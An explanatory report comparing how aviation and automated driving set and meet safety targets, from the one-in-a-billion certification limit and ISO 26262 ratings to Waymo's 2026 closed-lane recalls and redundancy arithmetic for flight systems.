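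The class therefore depends heavily on how people are expected to respond. After the 737 MAX crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had classed unwanted activation of the flight control software in normal flight as "major", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. That classification allowed the failure to be 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one.

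### The derivation of one in a billion

The figure comes from the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They reasoned that a new design should do no worse:

1 in 1 million × 10% = 1 in 10 million per flight hour, for all system failures together.

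This total was awkward to use. As the older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, explains, nobody could tell whether a design met it until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft numerically. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour, for each failure condition.

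The landing gear team could now check its own design without waiting for the autopilot team. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, compares this with a human lifetime of 100 years, or about 876,000 hours. Someone who spent that whole lifetime in the air would have less than one chance in a thousand of encountering a particular failure condition that only just met the limit.

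### Do the assumptions hold?

Accounts differ on the starting figure. Vincent's comes from the 1970s, when he says there were about four accidents per million hours from all causes. Ten per cent of that is four in 10 million, and he says regulators chose one in 10 million because they wanted an improvement. The two histories may be counting different kinds of accident. They agree on the later steps, but it is unclear whether the target matched the safety record of the time or was four times better.

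The figure of 100 failure conditions has even less support, since the European guidance says it is assumed "arbitrarily". If a complex aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total would be three in 10 million per hour, three times the original target. The FAA also accepts a calculated result up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion, because component failure rates are seldom precise.

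Even 100 failure conditions would be too many if each were as likely as the limit allows. A popular airliner type might fly 100 million hours in total. Over that time, each condition would be expected to occur 0.1 times, which fits the FAA's description of an event that it does not anticipate in the life of the type. But all 100 together would be expected to produce ten occurrences. The method works only if most failure conditions are much rarer than the limit requires.

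The limit for small aircraft depends heavily on the accident record. The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) starts from one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility for single-engine aircraft under 6,000 pounds. Systems again account for 10%, but the FAA assumes only ten catastrophic failure conditions because the aircraft are simpler. The resulting limit is one in a million per flight hour, 1,000 times looser than for an airliner. It tightens to one in 10 million and then one in 100 million for larger classes of small aircraft, and reaches one in a billion for small commuter airliners. The limit varies with the number of people on board, the complexity of the aircraft and the safety record that its users already accept.

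The FAA defends the airliner figure on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record of system safety. That record is good evidence for the whole method, which includes backups, testing and engineering judgement, but weaker evidence for the number itself, because nobody has run the same fleet under a different limit. Vincent complains that there is no systematic process for checking a safety assessment's assumptions throughout an aircraft's life, although engineers may return to them after an accident. He suggests using the data that modern aircraft record in service. The evidence matters for new aircraft too, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over crowded areas.

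### Outside the one-in-a-billion limit

The limit applies to failures that engineers can treat statistically. Several important causes of accidents fall outside it:

- **Mistakes in requirements, design and software.** The FAA relies on disciplined development to find these and does not ask for their probability.
- **Errors by pilots and maintenance staff.** The assessment has to consider reasonably foreseeable errors, but the FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on them.
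- **Hazards with their own rules.** These include the strength of the main structure, jammed flight controls and fragments thrown out by a disintegrating engine.
- **Sabotage.** The FAA excludes it from the external events that an assessment considers.

Calculation alone cannot show that a design complies. A calculated probability below one in a billion per flight hour is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen, and a separate rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe. The FAA adds that these probability values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate, so "one in a billion" is not a passenger's chance of dying in each hour of flight.

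### How carmakers rate a hazard

Under ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars, engineers take a possible malfunction in a particular driving situation and place it on three scales:

- **Severity**, from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
- **Exposure**, from E1 for situations that almost never arise to E4 for those that take up more than a tenth of driving time.
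- **Controllability**, from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, through C2, at least 90%, to C3, fewer than 90%.

The combination gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard lists the levels in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of ten means ASIL D, nine means C, eight means B and seven means A. Below seven, the carmaker's normal quality control is enough.

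Suppose a fault makes a car drift gently out of its lane on a motorway. The crash could kill someone (S3), and motorway driving is common (E4). If almost every driver would steer back in time (C1), the three numbers add up to eight and the hazard rates ASIL B. If the same fault turned the wheel too fast for most drivers to react (C3), the hazard would rate ASIL D.

The level decides how rigorously the carmaker must develop the system. It also sets targets for random hardware failures:

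| Level | Target failure rate per hour of operation | Dangerous single faults that the design should make safe or detect | Hidden faults that it should make safe or reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ASIL A** | None | None | None |
| **ASIL B** (recommended) | Below 1 in 10 million | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| **ASIL C** | Below 1 in 10 million | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| **ASIL D** | Below 1 in 100 million | At least 99% | At least 90% |

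ASIL D's maximum failure rate is only ten times higher than aviation's strictest limit, but the two figures measure different things. The ISO target applies to a breach of one safety goal, such as keeping the brakes working, whether or not anyone is hurt. Aviation's limit applies to an event that kills people or would normally destroy the aircraft. ISO 26262 says its failure rates have no absolute significance and are mainly useful for comparing designs.

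A carmaker may give a hazard a lower rating because the driving situation is rare, whereas an aircraft manufacturer normally has to assume that the fog its landing system is meant for is present. ISO 26262 also puts a rough percentage on the driver's chances of avoiding harm, which the FAA declines to do for pilots.

Like aviation's top class, S3 does not depend on how many people would die. A fault that could kill one cyclist gets the same severity rating as one that could kill a busload of passengers.

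### What happens to controllability without a driver

In a driverless car, nobody can steer back after the gentle drift on the motorway, so controllability goes from C1 to C3. This raises the total from eight to ten and moves the hazard from ASIL B to ASIL D. The target for random hardware failures becomes ten times stricter, even though the fault, the road and the likely injuries are the same.

Other road users may still be able to avoid some crashes. For example, a pedestrian can step back from a car moving forward at walking pace. The standard lets engineers take this into account.

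A second steering computer could correct the drift, but it would not restore the C1 rating. The second computer is part of the car's safety equipment, so the carmaker has to show that it is reliable and that one fault cannot disable both computers. In an ordinary car, the driver provides this backup, and ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for the driver.

Some hazards, such as a sudden and complete loss of steering at speed, already rate ASIL D, the highest level, with a driver present. Removing the driver can't raise their rating, but engineers must still account for the driver's absence. A driver who has lost the steering can at least brake, and in a driverless car the automated driving system (ADS) has to do the braking.

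All of this concerns faults. ISO 26262 does not apply if the ADS works as designed but misjudges a gap in traffic. Lawmakers have sometimes missed this distinction. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found an example in German rules, which require a driverless car to stay more than three seconds from a collision at junctions. A manufacturer can depart from this requirement after a systematic safety evaluation, and following ISO 26262 is accepted as sufficient. But a car that works as designed can still pull out too close to another, and ISO 26262 would not require anyone to check for that.

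### Which human driver?

The rules for driving behaviour have no equivalent of aviation's severity table. Under both the EU regulation and the earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than in a vehicle driven manually by a competent and careful driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

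A related idea is a "positive risk balance", which means that automated driving should cause less harm overall than human driving. In 2017, a German government ethics commission made this a condition for approving automated vehicles. It can give a different answer from the competent driver test because it depends on total harm. A system could pass by preventing many crashes that people cause, even if it caused a few that any careful driver would have avoided.

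German law has not settled on one standard. Nolte and colleagues found one passage that accepts the risk typical of local traffic and another that requires test cases to show that the car is safer than a human driver. Other passages rule out any danger to life. Taken literally, these would ban driverless cars, because no vehicle in traffic is free of risk.

Whether a driverless car is safer than a human can depend on which drivers it is compared with. The average driver figure includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Drunk drivers are involved in roughly 30% of US road deaths. Without those deaths, the national rate would fall from 1.10 to about 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober one.

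Location matters even more. In NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the fatality rate ranges from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The rate in Massachusetts is 0.57, so a robotaxi in Boston that matched the national average would have almost twice the fatality rate of its own state. The EU regulation guards against this by tying the comparison to the system's operational design domain (ODD), but Nolte and colleagues note that the UN lane-keeping regulation does not.

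Careful driving also includes more than avoiding crashes. Reddy and colleagues give the example of an automated car that parks safely but incompetently, across two spaces. They propose scoring cars in simulated situations on ten qualities, including anticipation, patience and communication, and setting the pass marks from data on good driving.

They also believe that it will be too difficult to show a positive risk balance from national collision statistics before a car goes into service, and that a car meeting their requirements would achieve one anyway. The first claim is persuasive, since national statistics describe human drivers on every kind of road and contain little about an unreleased system. The second is an assertion, because a car might do well in every situation on the list and crash in one that nobody thought to include, and they acknowledge that their list is incomplete.

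The safety researcher Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that definitions of safety based on net harm are too narrow for automated vehicles, according to Nolte and colleagues. For example, if driverless cars halved the deaths of vehicle occupants but killed more pedestrians, net harm could still fall.

British regulators also based aviation's limit on an accident record that the public already tolerated. They then divided the total among individual failures, which gave engineers a figure to check for each one before the first flight. Nobody has divided the human driver's record in this way, and doing so would be hard because most crashes involve a mistake in traffic rather than a broken part.

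### From deaths per mile to deaths per hour

Road safety agencies count deaths per mile, whereas aviation's limits are per hour. An average speed is enough to convert one into the other. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour:

1.10 deaths per 100 million miles × 30 miles per hour = 33 deaths per 100 million hours, or 3.3 in 10 million hours.

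The 2024 rate of 1.19 gives about 3.6 in 10 million hours. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which gives about 3.1, although the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second. The assumed speed has a larger effect. At 20 miles per hour the 2025 figure would be 2.2, and at 40 it would be 4.4.

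The road figure of 3.3 in 10 million is 330 times aviation's one in a billion, but the two measure different things, so the ratio doesn't show how much more dangerous driving is than aviation rules allow. The road figure covers actual deaths from every cause, including drunkenness and speeding, and includes people outside the vehicle. The aviation figure is a design limit for one failure condition among many. It covers events rather than deaths, though each event could kill hundreds of people, and it leaves out most human error.

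Reversing the derivation gives a fairer comparison with driving. One hundred failure conditions at the limit add up to one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding the other causes, which account for 90% of severe accidents, raises the total to one in a million hours. That is about three times today's US road death rate per vehicle hour, and each of those accidents could kill everyone on board. Airlines have since become far safer than the accident rate from which the limit was derived.

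Vehicle faults cause 2% of US crashes. If they also cause 2% of road deaths, they kill roughly one person per 150 million vehicle hours. This is well below the rate of one per 10 million hours that the Concorde calculation allowed for all aircraft systems together. Cars can achieve this lower rate without better equipment than aircraft because a driver can usually stop a faulty car before anyone gets hurt.

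The 2% share would be much higher without a human driver. Reddy and colleagues repeat a well-known official figure that human error is the leading factor in 94% of crashes. It comes from a survey that recorded the last failure in the chain of events, which need not be the only cause. In a driverless car, failing to see a cyclist or misjudging a bend is an equipment failure, so the ADS takes over nearly all of the risk that used to belong to the driver.

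The road fleet is also so large that even a rare fault would occur often. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, or about 110 billion hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. If every vehicle had a fault that occurred once in 100 million hours, the ASIL D target, the fault would occur about 1,100 times a year. At aviation's limit of once in a billion hours, it would still occur every three or four days.

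## How do roads and airspace differ as places to operate?

An automated driving system (ADS) must recognise the objects around it to drive even one city block safely, because the right path along a street depends on what other people are doing. An autopilot can fly an airliner across an ocean without recognising any object outside it. Controllers, radios and strict rules keep most obstacles out of an aircraft's way, but this protection is weakest on and near the ground, where pilots may have only seconds to react.

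### What the automation has to perceive

An autopilot steers by comparing measurements of the aircraft's position and motion with the path the pilots selected. Probes sense air pressure, which gives airspeed and altitude. Inertial sensors track rotation and acceleration, and receivers work out the aircraft's position from satellites or ground beacons. In an automatic landing, the autopilot typically follows a radio beam down to the runway and uses a radio altimeter to measure its height, but it does not check whether the runway is clear.

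An ADS needs similar measurements of its own position and speed, but most of its work concerns everything else on the road. It combines data from cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to detect each object, classify it and predict where it will go. The car can ignore a post at the kerb, but it should already be slowing down for a child there who is watching a ball roll into the street. Classification also prevents needless braking. A plastic bag may be the same size as a lump of concrete, but stopping hard for the bag could cause a rear-end crash.

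Goodrich and colleagues divide the road ahead by time. A car must respond immediately to anything less than about two seconds away, and needs a good picture of what lies two to eight seconds ahead to drive properly. At 70 mph, eight seconds is 273 yards. The prototypes of the mid-2010s mostly sensed only about the first 200 yards, partly because it is hard to tell which lane a distant object is in when the road curves and slopes. Beyond that they relied on stored maps, which would not show a lane that workers had closed an hour earlier.

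The ADS also has to read instructions meant for people, including hand gestures and traffic control devices. When NHTSA asked Waymo for information about school buses, it defined traffic control devices to include signs, signals, markings and other devices that use colours, shapes, symbols, words or sounds.

A driverless car can recognise an instruction to stop and still misjudge when to go. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations that NHTSA is now examining came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

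On an airliner, the crew still has to watch for hazards. Goodrich and colleagues list what an aircraft without a pilot would have to perceive, including other aircraft, flocks of birds, uncharted towers and the inside of storm clouds. A storm has no hard edge for a sensor to detect, and an ADS's experience with pedestrians would not help it much in finding one. Pilots generally stay at least 20 miles from an active thunderstorm, and the ground radar images sent to the cockpit can be more than 15 minutes old.

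### Separation in the air

Air traffic controllers using radar usually keep cruising aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Near airports, the horizontal minimum is often three nautical miles. Two airliners five nautical miles apart and flying head-on at the same altitude would meet in only about 20 seconds.

Each aircraft's transponder answers radar signals with an identity code and an altitude, so controllers can tell which aircraft each blip on the screen is. Controllers and pilots also use standard phrases, and pilots read instructions back so controllers can catch mistakes. Most of these exchanges still happen by voice, sometimes over noisy radios. Goodrich and colleagues considered automating them a significant technical and regulatory challenge, and one that carmakers were doing nothing to solve.

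Airliners also carry a collision avoidance system in case a controller makes a mistake. It sends signals directly to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to warn the pilots about any that may come too close. If the danger grows, it tells them to climb or descend, and coordinates with the other aircraft's system so that they do not both climb or both descend. In most airliners the pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly this manoeuvre by hand, although some Airbus models can fly it automatically.

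Pilots must follow an instruction from their collision avoidance system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their system's instruction to climb. The system on a cargo jet had instructed its crew to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

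Cars often pass head-on at a combined 100 mph with only a painted line between them. An airway, the aerial equivalent of a road, extends four miles on either side of its centre line, whereas a typical US freeway lane is 12 feet wide and leaves a car less than three feet on each side. *Autopilots*, a column in the aviation magazine AVweb shortly after the first fatal crash involving Tesla Autopilot in 2016, emphasised that roads have no enforced separation standards and that a car cannot climb to avoid a collision. In that crash, a truck turned left across a divided highway and the car went underneath its trailer. At cruising height, a controller would normally keep aircraft on crossing paths apart.

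### Where the order weakens

In uncontrolled airspace, which is mostly at low altitude and away from busy airports, air traffic controllers do not keep aircraft apart. Pilots watch for each other and may announce their positions on a shared frequency. Some small aircraft carry no transponder, so a collision avoidance system cannot detect them.

Even with controllers, order at airports depends heavily on people hearing, remembering and seeing correctly. At Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024, a coast guard aircraft entered a runway without clearance and stayed there for about 40 seconds before a landing Japan Airlines Airbus hit it. Five of the six people in the coast guard aircraft died, and all 379 on the airliner escaped. In Taipei in 2000, a Singapore Airlines crew mistakenly tried to take off at night from a runway closed for construction. The aircraft hit equipment parked there, and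 83 people died.

Jamming blocks satellite navigation signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones, which can make an aircraft's displays show the wrong position or set off false terrain warnings. Airliners can fall back on inertial sensors and ground beacons, and controllers can still guide them by radar where they have it. But the autopilot's great advantage over an ADS is that people have built signals for it to follow, and spoofing undermines that advantage. A car's cameras and lidar can often reveal that its satellite position is wrong, because the buildings do not match the map.

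### How much time is left

A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres per second. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and the car does not slow down:

20 metres ÷ 13.4 metres per second = 1.5 seconds to impact.

The UN's lane-keeping regulation, which is meant for motorways, uses a model driver who takes 1.15 seconds to perceive a risk and start braking. By then the car has covered more than 15 of the 20 metres, and even if it brakes at the model's full force, it hits the pedestrian at about 23 mph. To stop in time, it has to start braking within about 0.6 seconds. An ADS can react that quickly, but only if it recognises the pedestrian almost at once.

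Anticipation can matter more than fast reactions. At 20 mph the same slow-reacting driver would stop with more than four metres to spare, so a driver who slows down on seeing children between parked cars may not need to react quickly. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury and no deaths. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. By that account the car responded quickly, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly outside a school.

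Pilots usually have longer, though not always. The table uses typical speeds.

| Situation | Assumptions | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| **Airborne traffic warning** | Varies with altitude | About 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach |
| **Instruction to climb or descend** | Varies with altitude | About 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach |
| **Two small aircraft meeting head-on** | 120 knots each; the pilots see each other at one mile | 13 seconds |
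| **An aircraft entering the runway ahead** | 500 metres in front of an airliner landing at 140 knots | 7 seconds |
| **A fault during an automatic landing** | 50 feet above the runway, descending at 700 feet per minute | 4 seconds |
| **A pedestrian stepping out** | 20 metres ahead of a car at 30 mph | 1.5 seconds |

US rules let pilots fly by sight in visibility as low as one mile, but only in uncontrolled airspace. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn away, so 13 seconds' warning is barely enough. On the runway, seven seconds' warning may not be enough. An airliner that has just touched down at 140 knots covers about 500 metres in that time. It cannot stop in that distance or swerve as a car can, and it may be too late to take off again.

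The collision avoidance system helps least near the ground. In January 2025, an airliner approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with an army helicopter at about 300 feet, killing 67 people. The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it. The airliner's pilots heard a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision. They got no instruction to climb, because the system is designed not to give such instructions at low altitude, where a sudden manoeuvre is dangerous and false alarms are more likely.

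### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Airlines and pilots receive notices of closed runways before a flight, and a controller should not clear an aircraft to use one. A driverless car often has to detect a closure from a row of cones. Waymo had repeated trouble with this in 2026.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the events that led to the recall. On 11 and 19 April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways a total of six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

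Waymo gave two causes, which may have acted together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better cameras would not fix the second problem, because a car can detect every cone and still enter the lane behind them to avoid another hazard.

The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software intended to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help. NHTSA records that freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but on 29 July *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as just beginning.

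The problem came back in the autumn. Recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three probably involved the three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, which KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places in the same week. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but the recall documents are closer to the events.

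According to Rivers, a Waymo car met a police "traffic break" on Interstate 280 a day after the Burlingame incident. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris or a crash. The Waymo car moved to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front to slow it down. There are no signs or road markings to show drivers what to do in a traffic break. Hogan found his first one confusing too, but guessed that he should stay behind the police.

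California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from freeways. The DMV called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing the cars' repeated entry into zones with construction workers and equipment. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that a traffic break had also contributed to the order. Waymo then stopped all driverless freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

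The record fits the DMV's description of the episodes better than Waymo's, which was "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. Five cars in one day in April, seven in May and three in November made the same kind of mistake, which suggests a shared weakness in the software. However, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane incidents. The published counts show that the June update did not eliminate the mistake, but they cannot show whether it became rarer, because they leave out how many closures the cars handled correctly.

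On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering 4,488 vehicles:

- **Closed freeway lanes.** The cars may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix, and keeping the cars off freeways was the interim remedy.
- **Police hand signals.** The cars may fail to stay stopped when an officer is directing traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

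A human driver who loses sight of a traffic officer behind a passing bus assumes that the officer is still there and that the last signal still applies. Aviation has formal rules for the equivalent situation. A controller's clearance generally stays in force until the controller changes it, and pilots who lose radio contact have set procedures to follow. The controller also addresses each aircraft by its call sign, whereas a wave of the hand may be meant for the car, the cyclist next to it or a friend across the street.

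California has introduced a partial substitute for a controller. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that let emergency officials send a company an electronic request to keep its driverless cars out of an area. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This could protect a fire scene that will last for hours, but it would be too slow for a traffic break, since a car at 60 mph covers two miles in two minutes.

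The DMV will lift the freeway ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Potter reports that the proof must cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that the DMV has given no timetable.

### What carries over, and what does not

Recognising objects, predicting people's behaviour and choosing a path among them are harder on the road than in the air. Most airspace is empty compared with roads, and Goodrich and colleagues expected planning a manoeuvre to be generally easier in flight once the aircraft had good information about its surroundings.

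An aeroplane is harder to control than a car. In normal driving, steering and speed are largely separate tasks. To turn an aeroplane quickly, the pilot or autopilot has to coordinate the elevator, ailerons, rudder and engine power, because each affects the others. Goodrich and colleagues estimated from the number of controls and responses that even a small aeroplane's control system would be 2 to 2.5 times as complex as a car's, before allowing for the greater reliability it needs. A flight is also harder to plan than a drive, as a pilot's pre-flight duties show.

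Commentators disagree about how close aircraft are to flying themselves. The AVweb columnist thought the technology was nearly there and the remaining work was mostly regulatory. He cited a small aircraft that had flown a whole trip autonomously, and airliners' routine automatic landings. Goodrich and colleagues considered weather, pre-flight inspection and negotiation with controllers to be unsolved technical problems. Their case is stronger, because a demonstration flight on a suitable day tests few of these tasks, and an automatic landing relies on a crew and a controller to make sure the runway is clear.

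Carmakers could borrow from aviation, using features such as backup computers and methods for controlling a vehicle accurately, and aviation could borrow from carmakers. But neither industry's record is good evidence that its automation could do the other's job, because autopilots have flown millions of hours in cruise while almost never having to interpret a stranger's gesture, and robotaxis have driven millions of miles without having to avoid a thunderstorm.

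Even on the road, success in one setting may not carry over to another. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over all its driverless miles, and its cars kept running on city streets after the ban. But the same software and sensors were not good enough for a freeway with a closed lane.

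## What happens when equipment fails in flight?

Waymo could keep its cars off freeways after they had trouble with closed lanes. But an airliner that loses an engine over the Atlantic may be hours from the nearest runway, so designers have to build aircraft that can keep flying with broken parts.

### Fail-safe without stopping

"Fail-safe" means different things in the two industries. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found that writers on car systems usually apply it to a system that moves into a safe state when something fails. For a car, this often means standing still. They also repeat the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's point that a safe state is a property of the thing being controlled, not of its computer. Switching off a flight computer doesn't make the aircraft safe, because it is still several miles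 up and moving at 500 miles per hour.

In aircraft certification, a fail-safe design leaves the aircraft able to fly and land after a failure. Under the FAA's guidance on safety assessments, engineers have to assume that any single part or connection will fail on any flight, however unlikely, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. They then have to consider what else could fail before the aircraft lands. The main exception is a failure so implausible that any experienced person would dismiss it, and the FAA does not let manufacturers argue this from probabilities, even one failure in 100 billion hours.

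Some parts have their own rules. For example, a single brake failure must not more than double the aircraft's braking distance. In 1999 the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that airliners be able to fly and land with a flight control jammed in any position it can reach, unless the manufacturer shows that such a jam is extremely improbable. The Federal Aviation Administration acted on that recommendation in its 2024 rule.

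The single-failure rule applies only to failure conditions that the manufacturer has classed as catastrophic. Boeing classed the 737 MAX's software failure as less severe, so the rule did not stop the software from relying on one sensor at a time, a vane that measures the angle of the oncoming air.

### Spare systems

Airliners meet the rule mainly through redundancy, or having more than one independent way to do a job. If one engine fails when it is too late to stop on the runway, a twin-engine airliner must be able to take off and climb on the other. Most airliners have two or three separate hydraulic systems, whose pressurised fluid moves the control surfaces. Each engine drives a generator, and batteries supply essential equipment if the generators stop. Many airliners can also lower a small turbine into the airstream to produce emergency power.

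Computers need more than a spare, because a faulty computer may keep sending commands. *Reliability-based safeguarding of automated traffic systems*, by Heinrich, Plinke and Braasch, explains that a simple pair of channels can reveal a fault but cannot show which channel is wrong. Designers can make both channels switch off when they disagree, or add a third so that two can outvote a faulty one.

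Boeing's fix for the 737 MAX uses the simpler method. The software now compares two sensors and stays inactive if their readings differ too much, which is acceptable because the pilots can fly without it. An aircraft whose pilots steer through computers can't lose all of those computers, so it needs enough channels to keep working after a fault.

The Boeing 777 has three main flight computers, each with three channels that use different makes of processor. The Airbus A320 has different types of flight control computer, with different hardware and software. Engineers use this approach, called dissimilar design, to keep one design mistake from disabling every channel.

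Dissimilar software helps less than one might expect from the number of versions, because the versions can share errors. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. People tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and a mistake in the requirements can end up in every version.

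Spare systems also need to be kept physically apart. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the damage drained all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots without their normal flight controls. They could steer only roughly, by changing the power of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up while landing at Sioux City, and 112 of the 296 people aboard died.

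### The arithmetic of two channels

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a dangerous event and works back to the failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of two unrelated failures if the event requires both, and add them if either is enough. Adding is accurate as long as both probabilities are small.

Suppose an aircraft has two channels for some vital function and losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails on average once in 100,000 hours, the failures are unrelated, and a flight lasts 2.5 hours:

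2.5 hours × 1 in 100,000 per hour = 1 in 40,000 per flight, for one channel.

1 in 40,000 × 1 in 40,000 = 1 in 1.6 billion per flight, for both.

1 in 1.6 billion ÷ 2.5 hours = 1 in 4 billion per flight hour.

The pair meets aviation's limit of one in a billion, although each channel fails 10,000 times more often than the limit allows.

This result assumes that both channels were working at take-off. If one can fail without warning and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed rises to about 1 in 100 just before a test. On those flights, the chance of losing both channels is about 1 in 10 million per hour, or 100 times the limit. Testing every ten hours would reduce it to the limit, and an automatic test before each flight would restore the original figure.

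The FAA wants designers to eliminate hidden failures where practical, usually by adding a monitor that warns the crew. If they can't, they should prefer frequent automatic or pilot checks to maintenance at long intervals. When two failures, one of them hidden, are enough to cause a catastrophe, the 2024 rule also limits the probability of each. The hidden failure should have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and if it is present, the other should have a probability of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

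In one of the FAA's worked examples, two failures together have a probability of one in a billion per flight, but the design does not comply because the hidden failure alone has a probability of 4 in 1,000. The FAA added these limits because, if engineers looked only at the combined figure, some aircraft could fly for months with nothing to protect them from the next failure.

An aircraft may depart with some equipment the airline knows is broken, if an approved list allows it. The crew then starts the flight with fewer backups, so the FAA may limit how long the aircraft can fly in that condition.

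### One cause, two failures

Now suppose that 1% of the failures in each channel come from something that disables the other as well, such as fluid leaking onto both:

1% × 1 in 100,000 = 1 in 10 million per flight hour.

This is 400 times the figure for two unrelated failures. Adding a third channel would make almost no difference if the same leak could reach it. To stay within the limit, fewer than about one failure in 13,000 could have a cause shared by both channels, and nobody can measure such a small share before a new aircraft enters service.

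The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so a leak that would disable both channels breaks the single-failure rule however unlikely it is. Engineers check each area of the aircraft for systems that could damage others nearby, and work out what a bird strike, burst tyre or fire could damage. They also look for mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part.

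Maintenance staff can defeat redundancy by making the same mistake on every engine. One night in May 1983, mechanics fitted oil detectors without their seals to all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar, and the engines leaked oil after take-off from Miami. The crew shut one down and turned back, and then the other two stopped. The crew restarted the first engine and landed at Miami with no injuries.

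### When the autopilot disconnects

The requirements for the autopilot itself are much milder, because the pilots can fly without it. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes the main purpose of such a system as assisting the crew. The certification rule, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, lets it disconnect in flight but controls how this happens:

- Each pilot must have a disconnect button on the control wheel or its equivalent, within easy reach.
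- In normal conditions, disconnection may disturb the flight path only slightly.
- In rare or abnormal conditions, the disturbance may be large enough to cause non-fatal injuries, but the pilots must be able to recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.
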